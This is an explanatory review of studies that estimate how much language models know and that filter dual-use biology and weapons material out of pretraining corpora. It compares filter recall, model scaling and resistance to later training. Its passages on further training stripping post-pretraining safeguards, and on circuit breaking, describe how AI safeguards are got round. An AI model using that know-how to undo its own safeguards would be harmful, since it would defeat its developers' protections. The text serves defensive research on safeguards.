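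The forecasts also change the order of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. The paper counts this in the method's favor because GPT-4o had more training data. But the method also ranks a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters above GPT-4o on both theorems and diseases, which by the same reasoning should count against it.

The outside catalogues determine how finely to sort the answers, and that choice decided the result for Spangher and colleagues. But the checks weren't perfect. Two of the eight most frequent "theorems" from another model, Mistral 7B, were "List of Theorems" and "Theorem", presumably because web pages with those titles exist.

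### Extrapolating a hundredfold

To test the forecasts, the researchers took a random half, third or quarter of a model's answers and predicted how many new theorems the rest would contain. They repeated this 100 times with different shuffles, and the predictions were close to the true numbers for all the models. The results for diseases were similar.

This is good evidence for short forecasts, but the three tests correspond to t of 1, 2 and 3, while the published totals use t of 100. Orlitsky and colleagues' guarantee covers t only up to the order of log n, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13.

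The table gives the estimator's weights for t = 100 and the smoothing setting used for most of the models. These weights show what can go wrong when extrapolating this far.

| Times named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +7.7 | −26.4 | +52.4 | −65.2 | +52.0 | −25.9 | +7.4 | −0.9 |

A theorem named three times adds about 52 to the forecast. If the model happens to name it once more, its weight becomes −65 and the forecast drops by about 118, a large change relative to the estimated total of 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Smoothing makes the series much more stable (without it, the weight for a theorem named four times would be −100 million), but a few chance repetitions can still change the forecast a lot.

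Some of the published totals contradict one another, probably for this reason. The researchers estimated each total under a narrow definition and a broad one. The broad definition includes everything in the narrow one, so its total should never be smaller, but it is smaller in three of the 18 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, for instance, the estimate is 1,723 diseases affecting particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of every kind. The forecast of zero for Qwen2.5 7B may also result from positive and negative terms cancelling out, so it is poor evidence that the model had named every disease it knew.

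In the paper, changing the smoothing setting made little difference to the theorem totals, which suggests that the counts for those models were fairly smooth.

The totals also stopped growing at around t = 80, and the paper interprets the total at large t as an estimate of everything the model knows. But the weights level off as t grows, and raising t from 100 to infinity would change each by less than a tenth. The forecast would therefore flatten for any table of counts, even one drawn from a population with an unlimited number of kinds.

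A third experiment went wrong in another way. The models answered 340 biomedical questions, and for each correct answer the researchers counted the subject keywords attached to the relevant scientific papers. Mistral 7B's correct answers yielded 630 keywords, from which the formula estimated a total of 6,596. It would give almost exactly the same estimate if each of the 630 keywords had appeared only once. We can't tell the total number of keywords from a sample without repeats, so the formula just multiplies the number seen by a constant, about 10.5 for the setting used.

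Other researchers have adapted the same estimators. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good's formula to correct the count of distinct meanings in a small sample of a model's answers, which is usually too low. The formula is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, which is arguably better than giving a number that looks precise. *UCS* (2026) uses the smoothed estimator to choose examples for prompts and adds a correction that reduces the influence of the later terms.

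### Varied answers and stored knowledge

Another limitation is that even a perfect forecast could understate what a model knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total of 201 theorems is less than a sixth of the total for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Claude probably knew more theorems than that but kept giving similar lists.

In 30,000 lists, DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times and Brouwer's fixed point theorem 29,982 times, and it produced only 148 distinct theorems in total. When a model gives nearly the same list every time, few theorems appear only once, so the estimator forecasts few new ones, even if the model could discuss others when asked.

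Claude's sample was probably smaller as well. Its most frequent theorem appeared 5,008 times and made up about 5 percent of its valid answers. A theorem on every list of 20 would make up the same share, so the sample probably contained about 5,000 lists instead of 30,000. Sample size can't be the main explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 apparently had a full sample and still named very few theorems.

The paper itself uses the same procedure to measure how diverse answers are. In 1,000 answers about what job a language model might dream of having, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave three distinct jobs and the small Llama model gave 770. This roughly 250-fold difference does not mean that the Llama model knew 250 times as many jobs.

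The sensitivity checks also indicate that the estimated total does not measure stored knowledge. Clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. So did raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, and turning off a filter that excludes the least likely tokens. None of these changes affects the model's parameters, so a measure of stored knowledge should have stayed the same.

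Studies of other models have also found that one model can know more than another yet give less varied answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* compared the variety of claims that 27 models made on 155 topics. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, although larger models generally know more rare facts. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones, but none matched the variety in a modest set of web search results.

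The same paper explains that sending each model an equal number of prompts can understate the difference between them, because a repetitive model soon produces nearly all of its claims while a more varied one still has many rare claims left to produce. The researchers therefore used singletons and doubletons to estimate how complete each sample was, then cut the samples to the same level of completeness.

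Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar tested how much the form of a request affects the variety of a model's answers in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). They had models write about well-known members of various professions, such as chemists. Ten answers to one prompt mentioned between 1.9 and 4 different people on average, depending on the model, and raising the temperature added little. Asking for several people at once, or for alternatives to earlier answers, produced many more. In the most extreme case, ordinary prompting revealed 1 percent as much variety as persistent requests for something new.

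The answers to one prompt therefore give no information about what a different prompt would elicit, as with the fishing town's newspaper in the soup example.

How much a model reveals also depends on its willingness to answer. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models, most of them newer than those in the KnowSum study, for every fact they knew about 500 subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia. No model stated more than 35 percent of the facts in a reference collection. Claude Opus 4.6 stated 17 percent with brief reasoning and 31 percent with long reasoning, and the number of subjects for which it gave no facts fell from 90 to 15.

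In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it had the information but declined to answer, perhaps because of its safety training. Refusal and ignorance look the same in a count of answers, which is a serious problem for any subject that developers train models to avoid. When asked about 100 things that don't exist, GPT-5.4 also made 213 statements about 22 of them, so counts that include unverified answers will be too high.

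Some knowledge may never appear in a sample. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared models' answers with scores computed from their internal states. For 9 percent of the questions, the scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such facts don't appear in the table of counts, even as singletons.

KnowSum also counts only names. The paper acknowledges that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and that a machine would have trouble recognizing which techniques a proof uses. A later talk on *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* lists identifying singletons among things like code snippets and mathematical techniques as an open problem. Laboratory methods would pose the same difficulty.

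### Listing until the answers run out

Another approach is to keep collecting statements from the model instead of extrapolating. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, collected 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, using the answers about one subject to find the next. They did not exhaust the statements the model could produce.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether such a list ever ends by restricting it to narrow topics. All ten English runs on ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini ended, after an average of about 1,670 names of people, places and other things. The totals varied by only about 12 percent from run to run.

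The contents were much less stable. Two runs shared only about a third of all the names that appeared in either. The overlap was about half for the best-documented names and roughly a fifth for names missing from Wikidata, a public database. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Even so, each run probably missed many things the model could state, especially obscure ones, so a stable total doesn't mean the list is complete.

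The total also depended on the language and the model. The average across ten languages was nearly 3,900 names, and three of the runs never finished. Llama 3.3 70B stopped at an average of 737 names. Llama 4 Scout had produced more than 440,000 after four days and was still running, but most of its output was invented.

### Memorized text

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) applied Good–Turing extrapolation to something easier to check: how much training text a model has memorized word for word. It counted each distinct 50-token passage found in both the model's output and its training corpus as one kind. A computer can match these passages exactly, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

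"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" examined a billion tokens of output from each of nine open models and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorized passages per model. To estimate the total for each model, the paper first considered a method for counting fish. A researcher marks N fish, later catches K fish, and finds marks on L of them, which gives an estimated population of NK/L. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Models produce some memorized passages far more often than others, so the method's estimates were much too low.

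Good–Turing doesn't need that assumption, so Nasr and colleagues used it to assign probabilities to a new passage and to each passage already found. Their program repeatedly drew an outcome at random from these probabilities, added it to the counts and recalculated the probabilities. This gave better minimum estimates than Chao1 and two other methods.

The estimates were still far too low for at least one model. In the first billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers found about 591,000 memorized passages, from which they estimated a total of 3.56 million. When they examined 500 times as much output, they found more than 30 million, over eight times the estimate. They had presented the estimate as a minimum, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but it would have been a poor guide to the total. KnowSum hasn't been tested over a comparably long range.

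The extrapolation also ranked two models in the wrong order. From a billion tokens of output each, the estimated total was 4.37 million passages for Pythia 1.4B, a smaller open model, and 3.56 million for GPT-Neo 6B. With much more output, new passages from Pythia became scarce sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a good extrapolation needs a large enough sample, but it is hard to tell in advance how large that is.

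Neither Nasr and colleagues nor the KnowSum researchers counted hazardous knowledge. Nasr and colleagues counted memorized passages on any subject. These passages are only part of what a model knows, because a model can state a fact without having memorized any sentence that contains it.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a model with 20 million parameters that was trained on about 65,000 stretches of English text, more than it could store. The documents it memorized most were typically those with the rarest words, so unusual wording alone doesn't keep a text from being memorized. This doesn't contradict the finding that models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly, because the model was tiny and a document with unusual words isn't necessarily one that the model saw less often.

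## Removing dual-use biology from a training corpus, the Deep Ignorance experiment

Kandpal and colleagues tested what a set of documents teaches a model by deleting them and retraining the model. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues did the same for dual-use biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They used the full corpus for one model and, for the others, versions filtered to remove documents on the subject. Everything else was the same, so any large difference between the models should come from the missing text.

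Many developers filter their corpora for harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) sorts the filters described in 55 papers into eight strategies. But O'Brien and colleagues found no leading developer that had published precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or whether the filtering worked.

### A list of terms and a classifier

Training had two phases, pretraining and annealing. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of English web text, or about 410 million documents. Annealing used another 50 billion tokens from 89 million documents. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions.

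The filter also has two stages. In the first, a program flags any document that contains at least two scientific terms from a list of 6,178. The terms come from a collection of 24,453 papers that experts had assembled for WMDP, a benchmark that tests less sensitive knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues kept some of the papers for testing and drew the list from 15,231 of them. They had a language model pick out terms from each paper that rarely occur in ordinary writing, then asked it whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers.

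The second stage is a classifier, a small model that reads the flagged documents and scores how likely each is to be on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labeled documents, about a third of them on the subject. These included the experts' papers, versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages labeled by a language model. Because the classifier receives only the documents that the list flagged, it can keep some of them in the corpus but can't remove any that the list missed.

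Even the most demanding version of this procedure added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. Searching for terms takes very little computation, and more than 90 percent of documents never reach the classifier. About half of the added computation went into producing the rewritten examples, and that amount wouldn't grow with the corpus.

### How much the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared two filters. The strong filter uses only the list and removes every flagged document. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing. They also trained a model with an "extra weak" filter, which uses both stages throughout and removes a document only if the classifier gives it a much higher score.

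| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The strong filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. This does not measure how much hazardous material the corpus contains, because the three filters targeted the same subject in the same documents, yet the shares they removed differ by a factor of nine.

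The share is high because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Under the weak filter, the classifier rejects a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the extra weak filter, the threshold is 0.5. Their main results table omits the extra weak filter, so it is unclear whether that filter would have removed enough.

An appendix prints a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing text. Some are biomedical papers, including one on Crohn's disease. Others have nothing to do with laboratory biology:

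- a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring

O'Brien and colleagues think most removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were mistakes. Translation exercises may have confused the classifier because its training examples were all in English. The researchers acknowledge that the filters probably have high false positive rates, but they didn't measure those rates on the corpus itself.

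The classifier's training data included about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and a language model judged only 11 percent of them to be on the subject. If those pages were typical, roughly 1 percent of all pretraining documents were both flagged and on the subject. This is close to the 0.94 percent that the extra weak filter removed, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the classifier learned partly from the same judgments.

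The filter counts documents on a topic that stands in for hazardous knowledge, so even 1 percent would not be an estimate of the knowledge itself. It doesn't count the distinct things a reader could learn, so a page with the only description of some method adds no more to the total than any one of a thousand papers about the same vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so outsiders can't sort them into distinct pieces of knowledge.

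The share also depends on how broad the keyword list is. Sharma and colleagues' filter kept 4.5 percent of biology preprints, about half the share that O'Brien and colleagues' list flagged in ordinary web text. The two groups searched for different words, so the gap doesn't mean that the web is twice as hazardous as a collection of biology papers.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, using two formats. In the first, the model sees a question with four options and picks one. For this format, the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In the second, the model sees only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as most probable. Here they dropped only the questions that don't make sense without the options. Random guessing scores 25 percent on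 both. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the average score on four general tests, one of which is MMLU.

| Filter | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
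| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Each version of the test has only about a thousand questions, so the differences among the three filters on the proxy questions are small enough to be due to chance.

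The remaining advantage could come from documents the filter missed or from clues in the answer options. A side experiment provides some evidence for clues. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology text, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a score of 35 percent overstates how much the filtered models had learned.

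Deep Ignorance also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised the scores of the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

The filters did little damage to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weakly filtered model's higher overall average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without that test, the averages are 59.0 percent for the unfiltered model and 59.2 percent for the weakly filtered one.

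O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that they could remove so many harmless documents with so little effect, and they now think removing too little is the more common danger. The result makes sense if web text is very repetitive, because a model can then learn most of what was on a deleted page from other pages. But general tests mostly cover well-documented knowledge, so they would not detect the loss of rare, harmless facts. The separate test of ordinary biology also left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the proxy questions, yet a filtered model probably lost the most legitimate knowledge in those subjects.

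### Resistance to later training

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, which often removes safeguards that its developer added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject. The models' scores on the proxy questions rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The safeguards they added to other models after pretraining failed after much less training. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas the other models still had it and the safeguards only suppressed its use.

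O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes a model resistant, and they expect that enough good data would overcome that resistance. They hope the difficulty of collecting such data will be the main obstacle. The WMDP papers and questions, a fairly harmless substitute for truly hazardous data, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Later work increased this resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a corpus and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to become worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

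*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the studies so far that filtering gives lasting protection when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a narrow scientific topic or try to prevent a general behavior such as toxic language. It also cites OpenAI's report that one version of filtering was ineffective for its open model gpt-oss. Results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

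Removing a whole field may help with rare knowledge because the filter doesn't have to recognize a rare fact as dangerous. If the fact is in a paper full of the field's usual vocabulary, the filter removes the whole paper. A filter aimed at a narrow topic leaves the surrounding literature in the corpus, and a model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from it.

### When someone supplies the missing passage

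A model trained on filtered data can still be given the removed information later. To test whether it could use that information, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the removed subject and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when also given the abstract.

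The second condition resembles a web search that always finds the right page. Real searches also return irrelevant, misleading and contradictory pages, so a filtered model would probably do worse with a search tool than it did in this test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model. This limits how much the model adds, although it might still help someone understand a page they had found.

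The contents of the training corpus therefore matter less for a model that searches the web. A model would rarely learn a fact in training if it appeared on only one web page, but with a search tool it needs to find that page only once. The risk then depends on what is publicly available and how easy it is to find, and filtering the training corpus doesn't change either of these.

O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, can help with this problem. It trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when a given subject comes up. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering the questions even with the abstract in front of them. But further training easily removes circuit breaking, so it offers less protection in a model that anyone can download.

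The ability to use supplied text could be an advantage in a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave dual-use biology out of the model and give trusted researchers access to it in a separate database.

### A fixed list and a growing corpus

In tests, the list caught 98 percent of the documents on the subject, none of which came from the papers used to build it. This is encouraging for a growing corpus because new papers in an established field mostly use the field's existing vocabulary. A list can therefore catch findings that were unknown when it was made.

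However, the test documents were very similar to the ones used to build the list. They were other papers from the same expert collection, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged. The list had by definition caught all of the web pages, so the published percentages imply about 194 missed documents whether or not the test included those pages. The 98 percent figure is therefore the list's recall on scientific papers and rewritten papers, and its recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

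The benchmark scores also don't settle whether the filters have high recall, although O'Brien and colleagues argue that they must because the scores fell so far. The experts wrote benchmark questions from papers in the same collection that supplied the filter's terms. A low score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed the knowledge in those papers, but much weaker evidence about anything the experts did not include.

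O'Brien and colleagues recognize that their labeled examples are almost all scientific papers, while relevant knowledge might also appear in lectures, news articles or exams. So they made the rewritten versions, but used them only to train and test the filter, not to add terms to the list. A list like this is likely to miss text in everyday language or in other languages, and work that uses names newer than the papers behind the list. These gaps matter more as developers add languages and new kinds of sources, because the added text looks less like those papers.

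A filter that misses the same share of documents will also leave more of them in a larger corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents on a subject and a filter misses 2 percent of them, leaving 2,000. If the corpus grows sixtyfold with the same mix of text, the filter will leave 120,000. DeepSeek's V4 corpora are about sixty times as large as the one in this experiment. Many of the additional documents would repeat one another, but repetition makes a model more likely to learn their content.

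Larger models also need fewer mentions to learn a fact, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they will require more extensive filtering. The models in this experiment were weak even for their size. On the proxy questions with options shown, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent, compared with 65 percent for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A stronger model might learn a good deal from a few thousand documents that the filter missed, even if a model this weak would learn almost nothing from them.

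Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that a filter correctly classified as harmless. A longer filter list would not prevent this, because no single document would contain the knowledge.

The most direct way to check the list would be to read the documents it did not flag. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the corpus itself because labeling so much text is difficult. Labeling is hardest when the missed documents are rare. If one unflagged document in 100,000 were on the subject, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one, and the 375 million unflagged pretraining documents would still contain about 3,750.

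## Missed material and model size in three other filtering experiments

O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list mainly on documents similar to those used to build it. In the same month, August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which a filter did well on test documents and badly on a real corpus. To try to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they scored every document with a classifier and replaced those above a threshold with documents from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of documents. They then trained a model from scratch on the filtered corpus.

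The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP, the proxy benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues also used, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general tests did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported this result for the one they selected, so it may slightly overstate how well the filter works.

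Two-thirds of the advantage therefore survived. As in Deep Ignorance, missed text and clues in the answer options may account for some of it.

### The classifier that scored best

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They graded each classifier with an F1 score, which is close to 1 only if both recall (the share of the target material that a filter catches) and precision (the share of what it removes that is target material) are high.

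Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet, presumably with Sonnet rechecking what the small model had flagged.

The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The difference may be chance, since a second check that returns documents to the corpus can cancel the benefit of the first but has no obvious way to raise scores above those from unfiltered text.

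Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. Every harmful synthetic example directly answered a question on the subject, but a real page may mention a relevant detail in passing or explain it only partly. Sonnet might classify such a page as harmless. They also suggest that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, and that a model learns it better from examples. They did not test either explanation.

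Rarity makes a test on synthetic documents even less informative. Suppose a classifier catches 96 percent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless ones. If half of the test documents are harmful, 96 percent of the documents it flags are harmful. In a corpus where one document in 10,000 is harmful, a million documents include 100 harmful ones. The classifier catches 96 of those but also flags about 40,000 harmless documents, so only about one flagged document in 420 is harmful. To avoid discarding so much, a developer would raise the threshold for flagging, and the classifier would then first miss the harmful documents least like its training examples.

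The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content. This checks precision but can't show what the filter missed. Adding a list of names associated with such weapons brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing them. But the list and the classifier both came from material already known to be harmful, so their agreement is little evidence about documents that neither would recognize. Recall is unknown for rare material unlike the examples, and a score of 0.96 on synthetic text doesn't set a lower bound on it.

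### Medical passages in other documents

A filter that caught every document devoted to a subject would still miss passages about it in other documents. Rathi and Radford studied this problem using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but still good at related subjects such as biology.

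They trained a classifier to label individual tokens instead of documents. To create its training examples, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into thousands of features. They picked 600 features that respond to medical content and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labeled neighboring tokens that activated one, so that the label would cover a whole phrase about inserting a catheter and not just the word "catheter".

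About 23 percent of the documents in the FineWeb-Edu corpus contained no medical tokens. In another 37 percent, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40 percent or so had a small amount of medical text. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, so removing those would have left medical tokens in most of the rest. It would also have removed a lot of harmless text, because only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

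The 23 percent figure probably exaggerates how far medical text spreads. If the token classifier mislabeled 1 percent of harmless tokens, a page of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one false label. A model also learns very little from a stray medical word. The models that Rathi and Radford trained provide stronger evidence.

They filtered tokens in two ways. In masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't see it. For models with 521 million parameters, they compared token and document filters that lowered performance on medicine equally. The token filters lowered performance on biology less.

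### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the computation used to train the model with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used to train the model with token removal.

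The 30-fold figure is easier to trust than the 7,000-fold one. In these experiments, training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. One-thirtieth of the computation corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well within the range of sizes Rathi and Radford trained. One seven-thousandth corresponds to about 22 million parameters, but their smallest model had 61 million. The larger figure therefore seems to depend on extending a curve beyond the data, and "thousands" is a safer estimate than 7,000.

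Filtering also had a large effect in other tests. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Outside medicine, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. Another model graded answers to health questions that the models wrote in their own words, and it judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models started discussing temperatures, as if the question were about cold weather.

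Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they removed specialist subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. More of a large model's improvement comes from learning the subject itself, and a filtered model misses that part.

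"More effective" here means that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens as the models grow. The filtered models still improved on medical text with size, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Someone worried about misuse cares about what a model can do, and on that measure a large filtered model may still be more concerning than a small unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could also reverse in "U-shaped" scaling, where a sufficiently capable model learns a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Their results can't rule this out, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro has almost 900 times as many parameters as the largest model they trained.

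### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford then deliberately worsened their classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise that to about 19 percent. The first additional errors damaged the filter most.

Random errors probably weaken a filter less than a real classifier's errors would. If a filter misses a random 10 percent of medical tokens, the model trains on a small share of every topic. A real classifier might catch everything about heart surgery and miss everything about herbal remedies, because its training examples came from hospitals. Its average error rate could be the same, yet the model would train on all the herbal remedy material. Rare material is more likely to be missed in this way, and the experiment tested only random errors.

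One response to a poor classifier is to lower its threshold so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious, which raises recall but lowers precision. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, heavier filtering brought large enough models closer to the goal of performing poorly on medicine and well on other subjects, though it also made the models somewhat worse at everything. The proposed explanation is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on every other subject, and a large model can learn those subjects from what is left.

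Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the threshold of their best classifier instead of testing a bad one. Lowering the threshold also helps only if the classifier gives the missed text a somewhat raised score. A document in unfamiliar vocabulary might score close to zero, and a developer would have to discard most of the corpus to remove it.

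Their results on training with poor labels are more encouraging. They had a weak classifier label some text and trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents. This is a practical reason to classify tokens rather than documents for subjects with few good examples.

Developers also need to find gaps early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40 percent of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may notice a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

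### Viral proteins and model size

In both of these scaling studies, larger models also trained on more text, so it is hard to separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, kept the amount of training fixed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models read proteins, which are chains of amino acids written as strings of letters, and learned by filling in hidden letters.

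The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They filtered the data in nested tiers. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, the next removed only the viral proteins, and the narrowest tier used in training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Public databases record which organism a protein comes from, so this experiment largely avoids the problem of recognizing the target material.

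In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and a ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score of models trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones.

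The percentage for non-viral proteins is much more certain than the 36 percent for viral proteins. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 96 to 103 percent for non-viral proteins and from 13 to 60 percent for viral ones. There were only 31 viral test sets, most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, and the team trained each model only once. The general direction is well supported, since the effect of filtering also grew with model size on two other tasks. However, a larger model still gained some ability on viral proteins without having seen any in training.

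In Maiwald and colleagues' models with 650 million parameters, widening the filter had diminishing returns. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. With the narrower filters, error rose mostly on the virus families they had removed, so these models learned about each family mainly from its own examples.

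If language models worked the same way, a filter would have to find each rare topic separately, because removing neighbouring topics would do little to keep a model from learning one the filter had missed. But they may not, since texts on related subjects explain and refer to one another much more than proteins do.

The effect of filtering was also reversible, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. They add that their tests measure ability on viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet translates such scores into a risk of harm.

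### The number missed and the share missed

Unlike protein databases, a web corpus isn't labeled, so a filter will always miss some hazardous documents. In the invented example below, a corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of text, and the filter's recall stays at 95 percent.

| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Documents on the subject | 100,000 | 1 million |
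| Caught | 95,000 | 950,000 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Missed, as a share of the corpus | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The missed share is the same in both columns, but the number of missed documents is ten times higher for the larger corpus. To keep that number at 5,000, the developer would have to raise recall to 99.5 percent. If the filter misses documents at random, a fact that appears in 40 of the smaller corpus's documents survives in about two of them. In the larger corpus, the same fact appears in 400 documents and survives in about 20.

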